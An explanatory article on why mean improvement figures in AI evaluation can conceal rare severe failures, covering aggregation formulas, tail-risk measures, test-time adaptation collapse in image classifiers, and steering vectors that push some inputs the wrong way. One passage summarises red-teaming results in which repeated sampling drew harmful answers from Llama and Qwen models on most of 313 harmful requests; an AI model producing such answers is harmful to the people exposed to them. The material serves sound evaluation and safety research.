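# Average improvement figures and rare severe failures in AI safety evaluation

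## How an average improvement can contain a severe failure

Researchers and companies test AI systems on collections of tasks and usually condense the results into one number. A paper or announcement may then report that a method for making a system safer, or for keeping it accurate when its inputs change, leads to "20% fewer errors on average". This number lets readers compare two methods quickly, but it can be correct for a method that does slightly better on nearly every task and fails completely on one.

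Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures, and that a safety claim has to rule out those failures. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably by human standards, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in only four. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 17% to 69%. Only one person coded the papers.

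### The choices behind a headline figure

To compute an average improvement, an evaluator first divides the evaluation into *splits*, parts that are scored separately, such as one dataset, one language, one group of people, or one kind of image corruption. The evaluator measures improvement against a *baseline*, a system or score that is often the same system without the new method. The evaluator then chooses how to express the change on each split and picks an *aggregate*, a single number that stands for all the splits.

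An announcement can accurately describe the same improvement with different figures, depending on how it expresses the change. Suppose a classifier's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The absolute change, or the difference between the two values, is 8 percentage points. The relative change, which is that difference divided by the baseline value, is 10%. The error rate falls from 20% to 12%, a relative reduction of 40%.

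Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than AI research has. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect for any yes-or-no outcome, because neither gives a complete picture and because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate effects presented only in relative terms. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested how readers understood the two forms in a live BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told only that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, while others were given the risks as 19 in 100 and 9 in 100. Among the 1,093 readers who completed the survey, those given only the percentage had to guess the underlying risks, and their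 median error for the higher one was 11 percentage points. The other readers only had to remember the number, and their median error was zero. The guesses centred on roughly the right values, although many individual guesses were far off.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that relative figures tend to be more stable than absolute ones across populations with different baseline risks, so they apply better to new settings. The same guideline warns that a relative figure on its own overstates the effect when the outcome is rare. Even in medicine, only 8% to 20% of trials follow the advice to report both relative and absolute figures, according to earlier reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

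### One collapse among twenty splits

In a hypothetical evaluation with 20 splits, the baseline system scores 80% accuracy on every split. A new method scores 88% on 19 splits and 8% on the last. Mean accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on the worst split falls from 80% to 8%.

Write the scores as $x_1, \dots, x_K$, with $K$ the number of splits, and write $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$ for the same scores in ascending order. The (arithmetic) mean adds the scores and the geometric mean multiplies them:

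$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} x_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K} x_i\Big)^{1/K}$$

The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when $K$ is even. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and the highest quarter and averages the rest, which for $K$ divisible by four gives

$$\text{interquartile mean} = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=K/4+1}^{3K/4} x_{(i)}$$

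The worst-split result is simply $x_{(1)}$. When the splits are groups of people or examples, researchers call it worst-group accuracy.

Two further summaries describe the *tail*, the small share of cases with the worst outcomes. Let $F(x)$ be the share of splits that score $x$ or less. The $p$-quantile is the lowest score at which that share reaches $p$, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, averages the quantiles over the worst share $\alpha$:

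$$q_p = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge p\} \qquad\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_p \, dp$$

With $\alpha$ = 10% and 20 splits, CVaR is the mean of the two worst scores. For the new method these are 8% and 88%, which average to 48%. The integral matters here because a common shorthand gives a different result. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives that shorthand as the mean of all results at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. In the example the 10% quantile is 88% and every split scores 88% or less, so the shorthand returns 84%, the mean of all 20 splits. With few splits and tied scores, it is safer to count out the worst splits and average them.

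| Summary | New method against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% against 80% |
| Mean relative change in accuracy | +5% |
| Geometric mean of accuracy ratios | −2.4% |
| Mean relative change in errors | −20% |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | about −34% |
| Median relative change in errors | −40% |
| Interquartile mean of accuracy | 88% against 80% |
| 10% quantile of accuracy | 88% against 80% |
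| Mean accuracy of the worst two splits (CVaR, worst 10%) | 48% against 80% |
| Worst split | 8% against 80% |
| Harm rate (share of splits worse than the baseline) | 1 in 20 |

Every row is calculated from the same forty scores. A company could use them to announce 40% fewer errors on the typical split, and a critic could reply that the method is wrong 92% of the time on one split.

### Why the summaries disagree

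Part of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. Mean accuracy rises by 4 points, which is a 5% gain relative to the baseline accuracy of 80%, or a 20% reduction in error relative to the baseline error of 20%. Since every split here has the same baseline, the two means always agree on whether the method helped.

The geometric mean gets worse when calculated from accuracy but improves when calculated from errors. It averages logarithms, so each score's effect depends on the factor by which it changes. Accuracy rises by a factor of 1.1 on 19 splits and falls to a tenth of its former value on one. The gains contribute 19 × ln 1.1 = 1.81 and the loss contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the total is negative and the mean accuracy falls. Errors on the 19 splits fall to 0.6 of their former value, which contributes 19 × ln 0.6 = −9.71. The collapse multiplies errors by 4.6, which adds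 back only ln 4.6 = 1.53, so the mean error also falls. The results differ because, in proportional terms, the 19 improvements are larger and the collapse is smaller when measured in errors.

The two measures differ because a relative loss of accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while a relative rise in errors is limited only by the baseline error rate. An increase from 20% errors to 100% is a rise of 400%, and an increase from 1% to 100% is a rise of 9,900%. The two measures therefore disagree widely when baselines differ between splits. If the baseline in the example scored 99% on the last split and the new method still scored 8%, the mean relative gain in accuracy would hardly change, from +5% to +4.9%. Errors on that split would rise from 1% to 92%, a rise of 9,100%, and the mean relative change in errors would go from −20% to +417%. If the baseline had instead failed 60% of the time on that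 split, the same 92% error rate would have been a rise of about 53%, and the mean would have shown errors down by 35%.

The choice of baseline also affects the average. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, a guide to averaging performance results, warns that dividing by a baseline before taking an arithmetic mean can distort the size of differences and even reverse a ranking. In the example, the new method is 5% better on average when measured against the old system. But when measured against the new method, the old system is about 9% worse on 19 splits and 900% better on the last, which makes it 36% better on average. The geometric mean can't rank each system above the other in this way, because swapping the systems only inverts the ratio.

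The baseline may also be something other than the old system. *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to write instructions for language models, and defines a method's "mean relative gain" as its percentage advantage over the average of all the methods it compares. Applied to the two systems here, that formula gives the new method a gain of 0.4% instead of 5%. This definition is reasonable for ranking several methods, but a reader who took "gain" to mean progress over an existing system would misread the figure.

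The median and the interquartile mean differ from the rest because the collapsed split has no influence on them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied systems that learn by trial and reward, mostly on video games. They recommended the interquartile mean there because a few extremely high scores can dominate an ordinary mean. Two of the systems they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on a single James Bond game. Trimming both ends of the results removes a score like that, but it also removes a single catastrophic one. They rejected the median partly because zero scores on nearly half of the tasks would leave it unchanged. In the 20-split example, nine splits could collapse to 8% without moving the median from 88%. The interquartile mean is more sensitive, but six splits would have to collapse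 before it moved.

Some authors would use a different aggregate. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recommends the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, for results that are rates, because it penalises a system more for its errors. In the example, the harmonic mean is 58.7% for the new method and 80% for the baseline, so the new method looks clearly worse. Nematallah rejects such blanket rules and chooses the mean according to the quantity the reader wants to maximise, using the geometric mean if equal percentage changes should count equally and the arithmetic mean if equal absolute changes should. That seems the sounder principle, but safety readers often want an aggregate in which no amount of small gains can offset one collapse, and neither mean provides that.

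### How large a loss can stay hidden

The arithmetic mean will absorb a loss up to a definite size. Let $K-1$ splits each gain $g$ and let one split lose $L$. The mean change is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,g - L}{K}$$

and it is positive whenever $L < (K-1)\,g$. In the example $g$ is 10% and $K$ is 20, so the mean stays positive for any loss below 190%. The actual loss is 90%. Since a relative loss of accuracy stops at 100%, no result on the last split, not even zero correct answers, could have turned the average negative. With 20 splits this is so as soon as the typical gain exceeds about 5.3%. A typical gain of 1%, by contrast, can cover a loss of at most 19%.

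The same expression equals $g - (g+L)/K$, so the single failure lowers the reported average by $(g+L)/K$. With 20 splits, that is 5 percentage points, which turns the typical gain of 10% into a reported 5%. With 100 splits, it would be 1 point, and the reported gain would be 9%. Adding splits makes an evaluation broader and usually better, but it also makes a single collapse harder to notice in the mean. Repeated failures are easier to notice, since two collapsed splits out of 20 would bring the mean relative change in accuracy to zero.

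Using the geometric mean would only partly solve this problem. Nematallah notes that when one of ten values approaches zero, the arithmetic mean falls by no more than 10%, while the geometric mean can fall much further. A score of zero on one split would make the geometric mean zero. Short of that, gains on the other splits can still offset a large loss. The geometric mean improves as long as $(1+g)^{K-1}(1-L) > 1$. Since 1.1 to the 19th power is about 6.1, the last split could lose up to 84% of its accuracy, ending at roughly 13%, before the geometric mean of the accuracy ratios fell below 1.

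$L$ measures how far a score falls, not how much the fall matters. *Severity* is the damage a failure does, regardless of how often it happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The outcome is detrimental because it is worse than if nobody had deployed the robot, but it is hardly catastrophic. An accuracy of 8% would look the same in the table above whether the task was sorting holiday photographs or recognising a medical emergency, although failures in the second task can do far more damage.

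The table also omits *exposure*, the number of occasions for failure. The mean gives each split a weight of 5%. If the collapsed split made up 40% of real use, overall accuracy in service would be 56%, well below the old system's. If it made up one use in a thousand, accuracy would be 87.9%, and the seriousness of the failure would depend on how much harm those few cases do.

### Where a severe failure can sit

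In the example, the failure affects a whole split. This is the easiest case to detect, because a table of results by split shows it without further testing.

A failure can also occur within a split, where such a table would not show it. On one of the 19 good splits, accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. For every 100 inputs, the new method may have corrected 8 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected all 20 of the baseline's errors and introduced 12 new ones. If those 12 errors all involve one dialect or one type of patient, the new system is worse for those people. Detecting this requires comparing the two systems input by input or using finer splits.

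Finally, a failure may be too rare to appear in the test, in which case no summary of the test scores can show it. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a range of possible ones, so a prompt that produces no failures in a few tries may still have some probability of failure, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, always following the model's most probable wording, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Counting a single harmful answer in 10,000 as a failure is a strict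 standard, and most individual users would never see such an answer. But a service that handles a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily even if its failure rate were one in a million.

The size of a clean test limits what it can rule out. If failures occur independently at a rate $\varepsilon$, then $n$ tests show none with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To conclude that the true rate is below $\varepsilon$, with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, an evaluator therefore needs at least

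$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

tests without a single failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the bound to laser-based object detection, gives the usual approximation for $\delta$ = 5%: about $3/\varepsilon$ tests, the "rule of three". Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

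Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, are still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts also barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77. Clinical trials have the same limitation, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that they cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms.

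### When an average is the right figure

When errors are frequent, about equally harmful and easy to undo, a decision-maker should use the mean, because it is proportional to the total harm. Across 20,000 requests spread evenly over the 20 splits, the baseline makes 4,000 errors and the new method 3,200. If each error means that someone clicks "undo", the new method saves 800 clicks. The remaining errors cluster in one place, but that matters only to the people who work there. Averaging percentages, which *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls a surprisingly common error, also distorts the result little when the baselines are close to one another.

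Averages are also steadier than the alternatives. The mean of 20 equally noisy, independent splits has about 4.5 times less sampling error than a single split, whereas the lowest of 20 noisy scores will look bad partly by chance. Using medians on 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues needed about 25 repeated training runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement, far more than most research groups can run. They needed considerably fewer with the interquartile mean. An aggregate that varies widely between repetitions cannot support any comparison, however well it reflects the worst case in principle. Kaur warns about rare events but finds current benchmarks adequate for harms that occur often. At a rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts without a failure is stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

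The mean and the tail can also rank models similarly. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used AI judges to score the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, then computed each model's mean harm score and its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. In the paper's summary, the two measures put the models in almost the same order, with only second and third place swapped, although the paper argues that means conceal large differences in the tail. The two models that swap, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have nearly equal means (0.46 and 0.45, respectively), and their tail scores (3.50 and 3.78) differ by 8%. Someone choosing among these 11 models on these prompts could have used the mean nearly as well as the CVaR.

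## Adapting image classifiers during use: mean gains and the conditions made worse

An image classifier usually becomes less accurate when new photographs differ from the ones it was trained on, for example because they are darker, noisier or out of focus. *Test-time adaptation* methods adjust the classifier while it is in use, learning only from the new images, without correct labels. These methods produce large average gains on standard tests, but under some conditions they leave the classifier worse than it was before adaptation.

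### How a classifier adapts without labels

Most of these methods work on a network's normalisation layers. Inside the network, each layer computes many numerical features of an image, called channels. A batch-normalisation layer takes a channel value $x$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

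In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ keep the values they had after training. Fog or sensor noise changes the typical size of the channel values, so the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit. BN-adapt, the simplest remedy, recomputes them from each incoming batch of images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method, TENT, measures the classifier's uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted class probabilities $p_c$:

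$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For each batch, TENT recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes its predictions, and then moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and their new values take effect from the next batch. The method relies on confident predictions generally being correct more often, but it cannot check whether any particular one is correct.

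### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption from four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. This produced ImageNet-C, which has 75 conditions. They built CIFAR-10-C the same way from 10,000 small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich aimed to measure average-case performance, which they distinguished from the worst-case performance studied in research on adversarial attacks.

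Their summary figure, the mean corruption error (mCE), compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating, but it also gives the conditions unequal weight. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports AlexNet's error as 56% on brightness and 92% on impulse noise, so one extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. A more serious problem for anyone looking for harm is that the formula adds up the errors at a corruption's five severities before comparing anything, so a gain at a strong severity can hide a loss at a mild one.

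TENT reached an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, a record at the time. The TENT paper reported an 18% relative improvement over test-time normalisation (BN-adapt), not over the unadapted classifier. The paper's error rates give a smaller improvement. The fall from BN-adapt's 49.9% to 44.0% is a 12% reduction, or 15% using the 42.3% that TENT reached when it could adapt to the images before answering. The paper averaged its results for each corruption type over the severities, so they could not have shown a loss confined to mild corruption. It did report one clear failure, in which TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% for a classifier trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers.

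### Seventy-five conditions examined separately

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, scored each condition of CIFAR-10-C separately. They compared an unadapted classifier with BN-adapt, TENT and their own version of EATA. EATA is related to TENT but learns only from images that the classifier is fairly confident about and that differ from those it has already used. Each condition had 10,000 images, in batches of 200. Every method started each condition with a fresh copy of the classifier, so no adaptation carried over.

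TENT raised mean accuracy from 73.5% to 86.8%, which halved the errors. The gain was 13.29 points, with a 95% interval from 10.28 to 16.29. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval comes from resampling the 75 conditions as if they were independent, and the five severities of one corruption resemble each other. BN-adapt gained 12.17 points, so TENT's learning step added about one point to the gain from recomputing the statistics. EATA gained 12.25 points.

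The gains were very uneven. TENT raised accuracy by 27.95 points on noise, 15.42 on blur, 8.37 on digital artefacts and 5.10 on weather. Across all types, it added 3.97 points at the mildest severity and 24.93 at the strongest. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 66.96%.

Yet TENT did worse than no adaptation on 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. BN-adapt and EATA did worse on the same 6 and on fog at severity 2.

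Guha Majumdar and Saha report that for brightness at severity 1, TENT lost 1.14 percentage points of accuracy, EATA 0.89 and BN-adapt 0.79. TENT's loss amounts to 114 more wrong answers in 10,000. The relative increase in errors looks larger because the baseline error is small. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tested what appears to be the same classifier and found an error of 9.3% for brightness at the strongest severity. The error should be lower at the mildest severity, so TENT's loss means at least 12% more errors, or 19% more if the unadapted error was 6%. The loss is still minor, since the classifier gets roughly nine images in ten right, and Guha Majumdar and Saha's chart shows losses close to zero in the other harmed conditions too.

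A severe loss on that one condition would have changed the average only slightly. If accuracy there had dropped to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, TENT's mean gain would have fallen by about 1.1 points to 12.2, well inside the published interval. Reporting the worst split would not have revealed the actual losses, because they occurred where accuracy was highest, while the lowest accuracy improved by 40 points.

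The harm rate, here the share of the 75 conditions made worse, reveals losses that a mean gain can hide. Guha Majumdar and Saha report 8.0% for TENT and 9.3% for each of the other two methods. The rate should be reported with the size of the losses, because TENT is the safest of the three by harm rate but has the largest losses on the conditions it harms. A drop of 0.1 points also counts as much as a collapse, and some small losses could be chance, since an accuracy near 90% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of conditions. An outdoor camera is exposed to mild brightness changes every day but may rarely be exposed to severe impulse noise, so it could spend far more than 8% of its time in the harmed conditions.

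### Why the harm falls on the easy images

The unadapted classifier was already at least 90% accurate on the conditions that adaptation made worse. Adaptation could correct at most 10% of the images in those conditions, but it could introduce errors in any of the rest. On impulse noise at severity 5, the unadapted classifier got nearly three in four images wrong, so adaptation had many more errors to correct.

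Most of TENT's 1.14-point loss seems to come from recomputing the statistics, since BN-adapt, which does this without a learning step, lost 0.79 points. The learning step, which sharpens predictions, accounts for the remaining third or so. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest instead that the learning step is the main cause, because sharpening predictions that are already right and confident leaves little to gain and some room to overshoot. They regard the recomputed statistics as close to harmless under mild corruption. But BN-adapt probably loses accuracy because it discards means and deviations estimated from the whole training set, which still fit mildly corrupted images well, and replaces them with noisier estimates from 200 images. In a separate test on stronger corruptions, its accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 images to 83.62% with batches of 512, as one would expect if noisy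 estimates reduced accuracy.

The study covers one classifier and one dataset, but other work has found harm elsewhere. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, examined CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Methods that helped it with changes of style, such as drawings instead of photographs, could lower its accuracy on corrupted photographs. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, found that adaptation methods sometimes fail catastrophically when used in a different scenario from the one their settings were chosen for.

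*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) reports a much more severe case, comparing TENT with a longer run of the same method on 15 corruption types. The longer run has the higher mean accuracy, 53.2% against 51.1%, so anyone choosing by the mean would pick it. It gains an average of about 5 points across 13 of the types, but accuracy falls from 18.7% to 0.9% on snow and from 20.0% to 0.5% on frost.

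### Collapse

Prolonged adaptation can destroy accuracy because low entropy does not require correct answers. A classifier that gives every image the same label with full confidence has an entropy of zero. Lowering the entropy mostly strengthens right answers while most predictions are right, but once many are wrong, each step strengthens the errors. The altered parameters carry over to the next batch, where the classifier makes more errors and learns from them.

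Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed this on images with Gaussian noise. The classifier stayed stable at severity 3, but at severity 5 the gradients, which set the size of each learning step, suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero as the classifier assigned nearly everything to one class. It then stopped learning and could not recover by itself. It was also extremely confident, so their method, SAR, restores the original parameters when entropy is very low. They found that three ordinary circumstances make adaptation unstable: several corruptions mixed together, small batches, and streams in which some classes are much more common than others. All three distort the estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

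Many later methods try to prevent collapse by adding a second copy of the network, a "teacher", to supply the labels that the adapting copy learns from. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average, with weight $m$ on their old values and $1-m$ on the adapting copy's at each step. After $n$ steps, the teacher's original parameters have weight $m^n$. With the usual $m = 0.999$, that weight is 37% after 1,000 batches and 0.7% after 5,000. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, conclude that this averaging only delays the build-up of errors.

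Researchers use "collapse" in two senses. Niu and colleagues mean that the classifier predicts a single class. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) mean any fall below the unadapted classifier's accuracy, even by one point. Most losses in the published long streams are far larger, as TENT's results show.

| Stream without resets | Images | TENT, mean accuracy | Unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|
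| CIFAR-10-C (Wang, Fink and colleagues) | 150,000 | 79.3% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C (Wang, Fink and colleagues) | 150,000 | 39.1% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-C in sequence (Press and colleagues) | 750,000 | 15.6% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, repeated 20 times (Sójka and colleagues) | 3 million | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| Slowly changing corruptions, easy level (Press and colleagues) | 7.5 million | 3.9% | 34.1% |

The means also don't show when the damage occurred. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's error was 37.2% on the first corruption, compared with 73.0% without adaptation. By the fifteenth, its error was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% without adaptation. BN-adapt, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, performed much better than the unadapted classifier in all five streams.

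Press and colleagues built their stream of 7.5 million images because the usual test of 750,000 had given misleading results for several methods. ETA, which is EATA without its penalty for drifting from the original parameters, scored 43.8% on the shorter test, against 18.0% for the unadapted classifier. On the medium level of the longer test, it scored 1.1%, against 17.3%. EATA avoided this collapse with one type of network. With a vision transformer, it scored higher than the unadapted classifier on the shorter test (44.4% against 40.1%) but lower on the longer one (38.5% against 42.0%).

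Newer methods still have this problem. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested methods published between 2022 and 2025 on the same kind of stream, and most failed at its hard level. One of them, CMF, averaged 38.3% accuracy over the three levels with a vision transformer, slightly better than the unadapted network's 37.2%. At the hard level, however, accuracy fell from 14.8% to 1.8% with CMF.

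The remedies that work best limit how far the classifier can drift. Press and colleagues restored the original parameters every 1,000 batches, and this crude method matched or beat every other method they tried. Lim and colleagues reset only the later layers, and only when predictions concentrate unusually on a few classes. At the hard level, this raised accuracy from 15.4% with fixed resets to 22.2%. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets when it detects drift, and gained 2 to 3 points over fixed resets on streams of a million images. Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher. Across 40 long tests, methods with a moving teacher lost accuracy in 21, while those with a frozen one fell below the unadapted classifier in 3. However, freezing the teacher also blocks useful learning, and in one test it lowered a method's accuracy by 17.4 points.

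### How long a test of stability has to be

Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested for collapse by running each method through 256 consecutive batches without a reset, cycling through six corruptions at severity 5. They found no collapse. TENT scored 74.37% on its first block of Gaussian noise and 76.37% on its second, 160 batches later.

The result is correct for that stream, but the stream was short. The published percentages suggest batches of 64 images, or about 16,400 images in total. On the same benchmark, Wang, Fink and colleagues saw TENT deteriorate after three corruption types, or 30,000 images, and Sójka and colleagues measured it at 20.1% over 3 million images. The second block of noise also probably contained the same images as the first, because BN-adapt, which has no memory, scored exactly 72.46% on both. If so, TENT's two-point improvement came on images it had already adapted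 to.

More images of the same kind would not be enough on their own to establish the risk of collapse. The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but in a continuing stream the risk grows as errors accumulate, so results from the first 256 batches are weak evidence about the next 256. Sójka and colleagues give an example in which a teacher model that updated very slowly outperformed a frozen one over 20 repetitions of a test sequence but performed much worse than it by 100 repetitions. All the batches in one stream also count as only one trial of whether a stream collapses, and the order of corruptions, the batch size and the balance of classes can each change the outcome.

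Showing that a system is stable therefore requires a test at least as long as the system will run without a reset, repeated over many different streams. A camera that classifies 30 images a second gets through 16,400 images in nine minutes, and even 7.5 million in less than three days. Regular resets make such testing manageable. If the system returns to its original parameters every 1,000 batches, an evaluator only has to test separate stretches of 1,000 batches, drawn from the conditions the system will meet. If 59 independent stretches show no collapse, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of stretches would collapse.

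## Steering vectors: a positive mean effect and inputs pushed the wrong way

A steering vector changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers compute a direction from pairs of contrasting examples and add it to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Adding the direction should strengthen a behaviour such as honesty or refusal, and subtracting it should weaken that behaviour. In published tests, the mean effect is usually as intended, but the behaviour shifts the opposite way on about a third of inputs. These inputs are in the same datasets as the ones that improve, so a table of mean results for each dataset split does not show them.

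### How a steering vector works

Most of the studies below use contrastive activation addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, explains the method using short-sightedness as an example. A question offers the model 100 dollars after a week (A) or 10 dollars now (B). The researcher runs the model once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activations at the answer letter in one layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Braun used, each recording is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

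Let $a(x_i, y_i^+)$ be the recording for question $x_i$ with the answer that matches the behaviour, and $a(x_i, y_i^-)$ the recording with the other answer. The steering vector is the mean difference over $N$ questions:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

During use, the researcher adds $\lambda s$ to the activations in that layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

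The usual measure of the effect compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word or letter. For one input,

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-) \qquad\qquad \Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x)$$

A rise of one unit in $m$ multiplies the odds of the desired answer over the other by $e$, about 2.7. The share of $n$ test inputs that move in the unintended direction is

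$$W = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \Delta m(x_i) < 0\}$$

This wrong-way share is a harm rate counted over inputs instead of test conditions.

### A mean of +1 with 40% of inputs moved the wrong way

Suppose steering raises $m$ by 3 units on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 units on the other 40%. The mean effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1, and the median is +3. If the effects are proportional to the steering strength $\lambda$, doubling $\lambda$ doubles the mean to +2. Steering still lowers $m$ on 40% of inputs, but now by 4 units instead of 2. An evaluator who chose the strength with the higher mean would choose the setting that does more damage on those inputs.

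The effect on the model's answers depends on where the inputs start. The probabilities below count only the two answers on offer.

| $m$ before steering, all inputs | Mean probability of the desired answer | Inputs on which the model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% → 54.7% | none → 60% |
| +1 | 73.1% → 69.7% | all → 60% |
| +3 | 95.3% → 89.1% | all → all |

The mean change in $m$ is +1 in every row, but in the second and third rows steering makes the desired answer less likely on average, because an increase in $m$ adds little probability when the model already favours that answer. A positive mean change in logits therefore doesn't guarantee that steering makes the desired answer more likely, even on average.

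### Wrong-way shares in published tests

Early work on steering mostly reported aggregate effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and counted an input as moving the wrong way if $m$ tended to fall as the strength rose. In several datasets, almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. In some, such as the one on short-sighted rewards, the inputs formed two clusters, much as in the example above.

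The answer format was part of the cause. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these answers in the training data. These biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (May 2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether better training prompts would help. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, with 250 training and 500 test samples for each combination of dataset and prompt type. The seven prompt types combined filled-in answers, explicit instructions and five worked examples in different ways. Every type raised $m$ when averaged over the datasets, and none was clearly best. But 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type.

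The share of inputs that steering pushed the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that responded worst, about half the samples moved the wrong way, and the mean also fell for some prompt types. The positive overall average does not show that steering backfired on some datasets as a whole and on individual inputs within datasets that improved.

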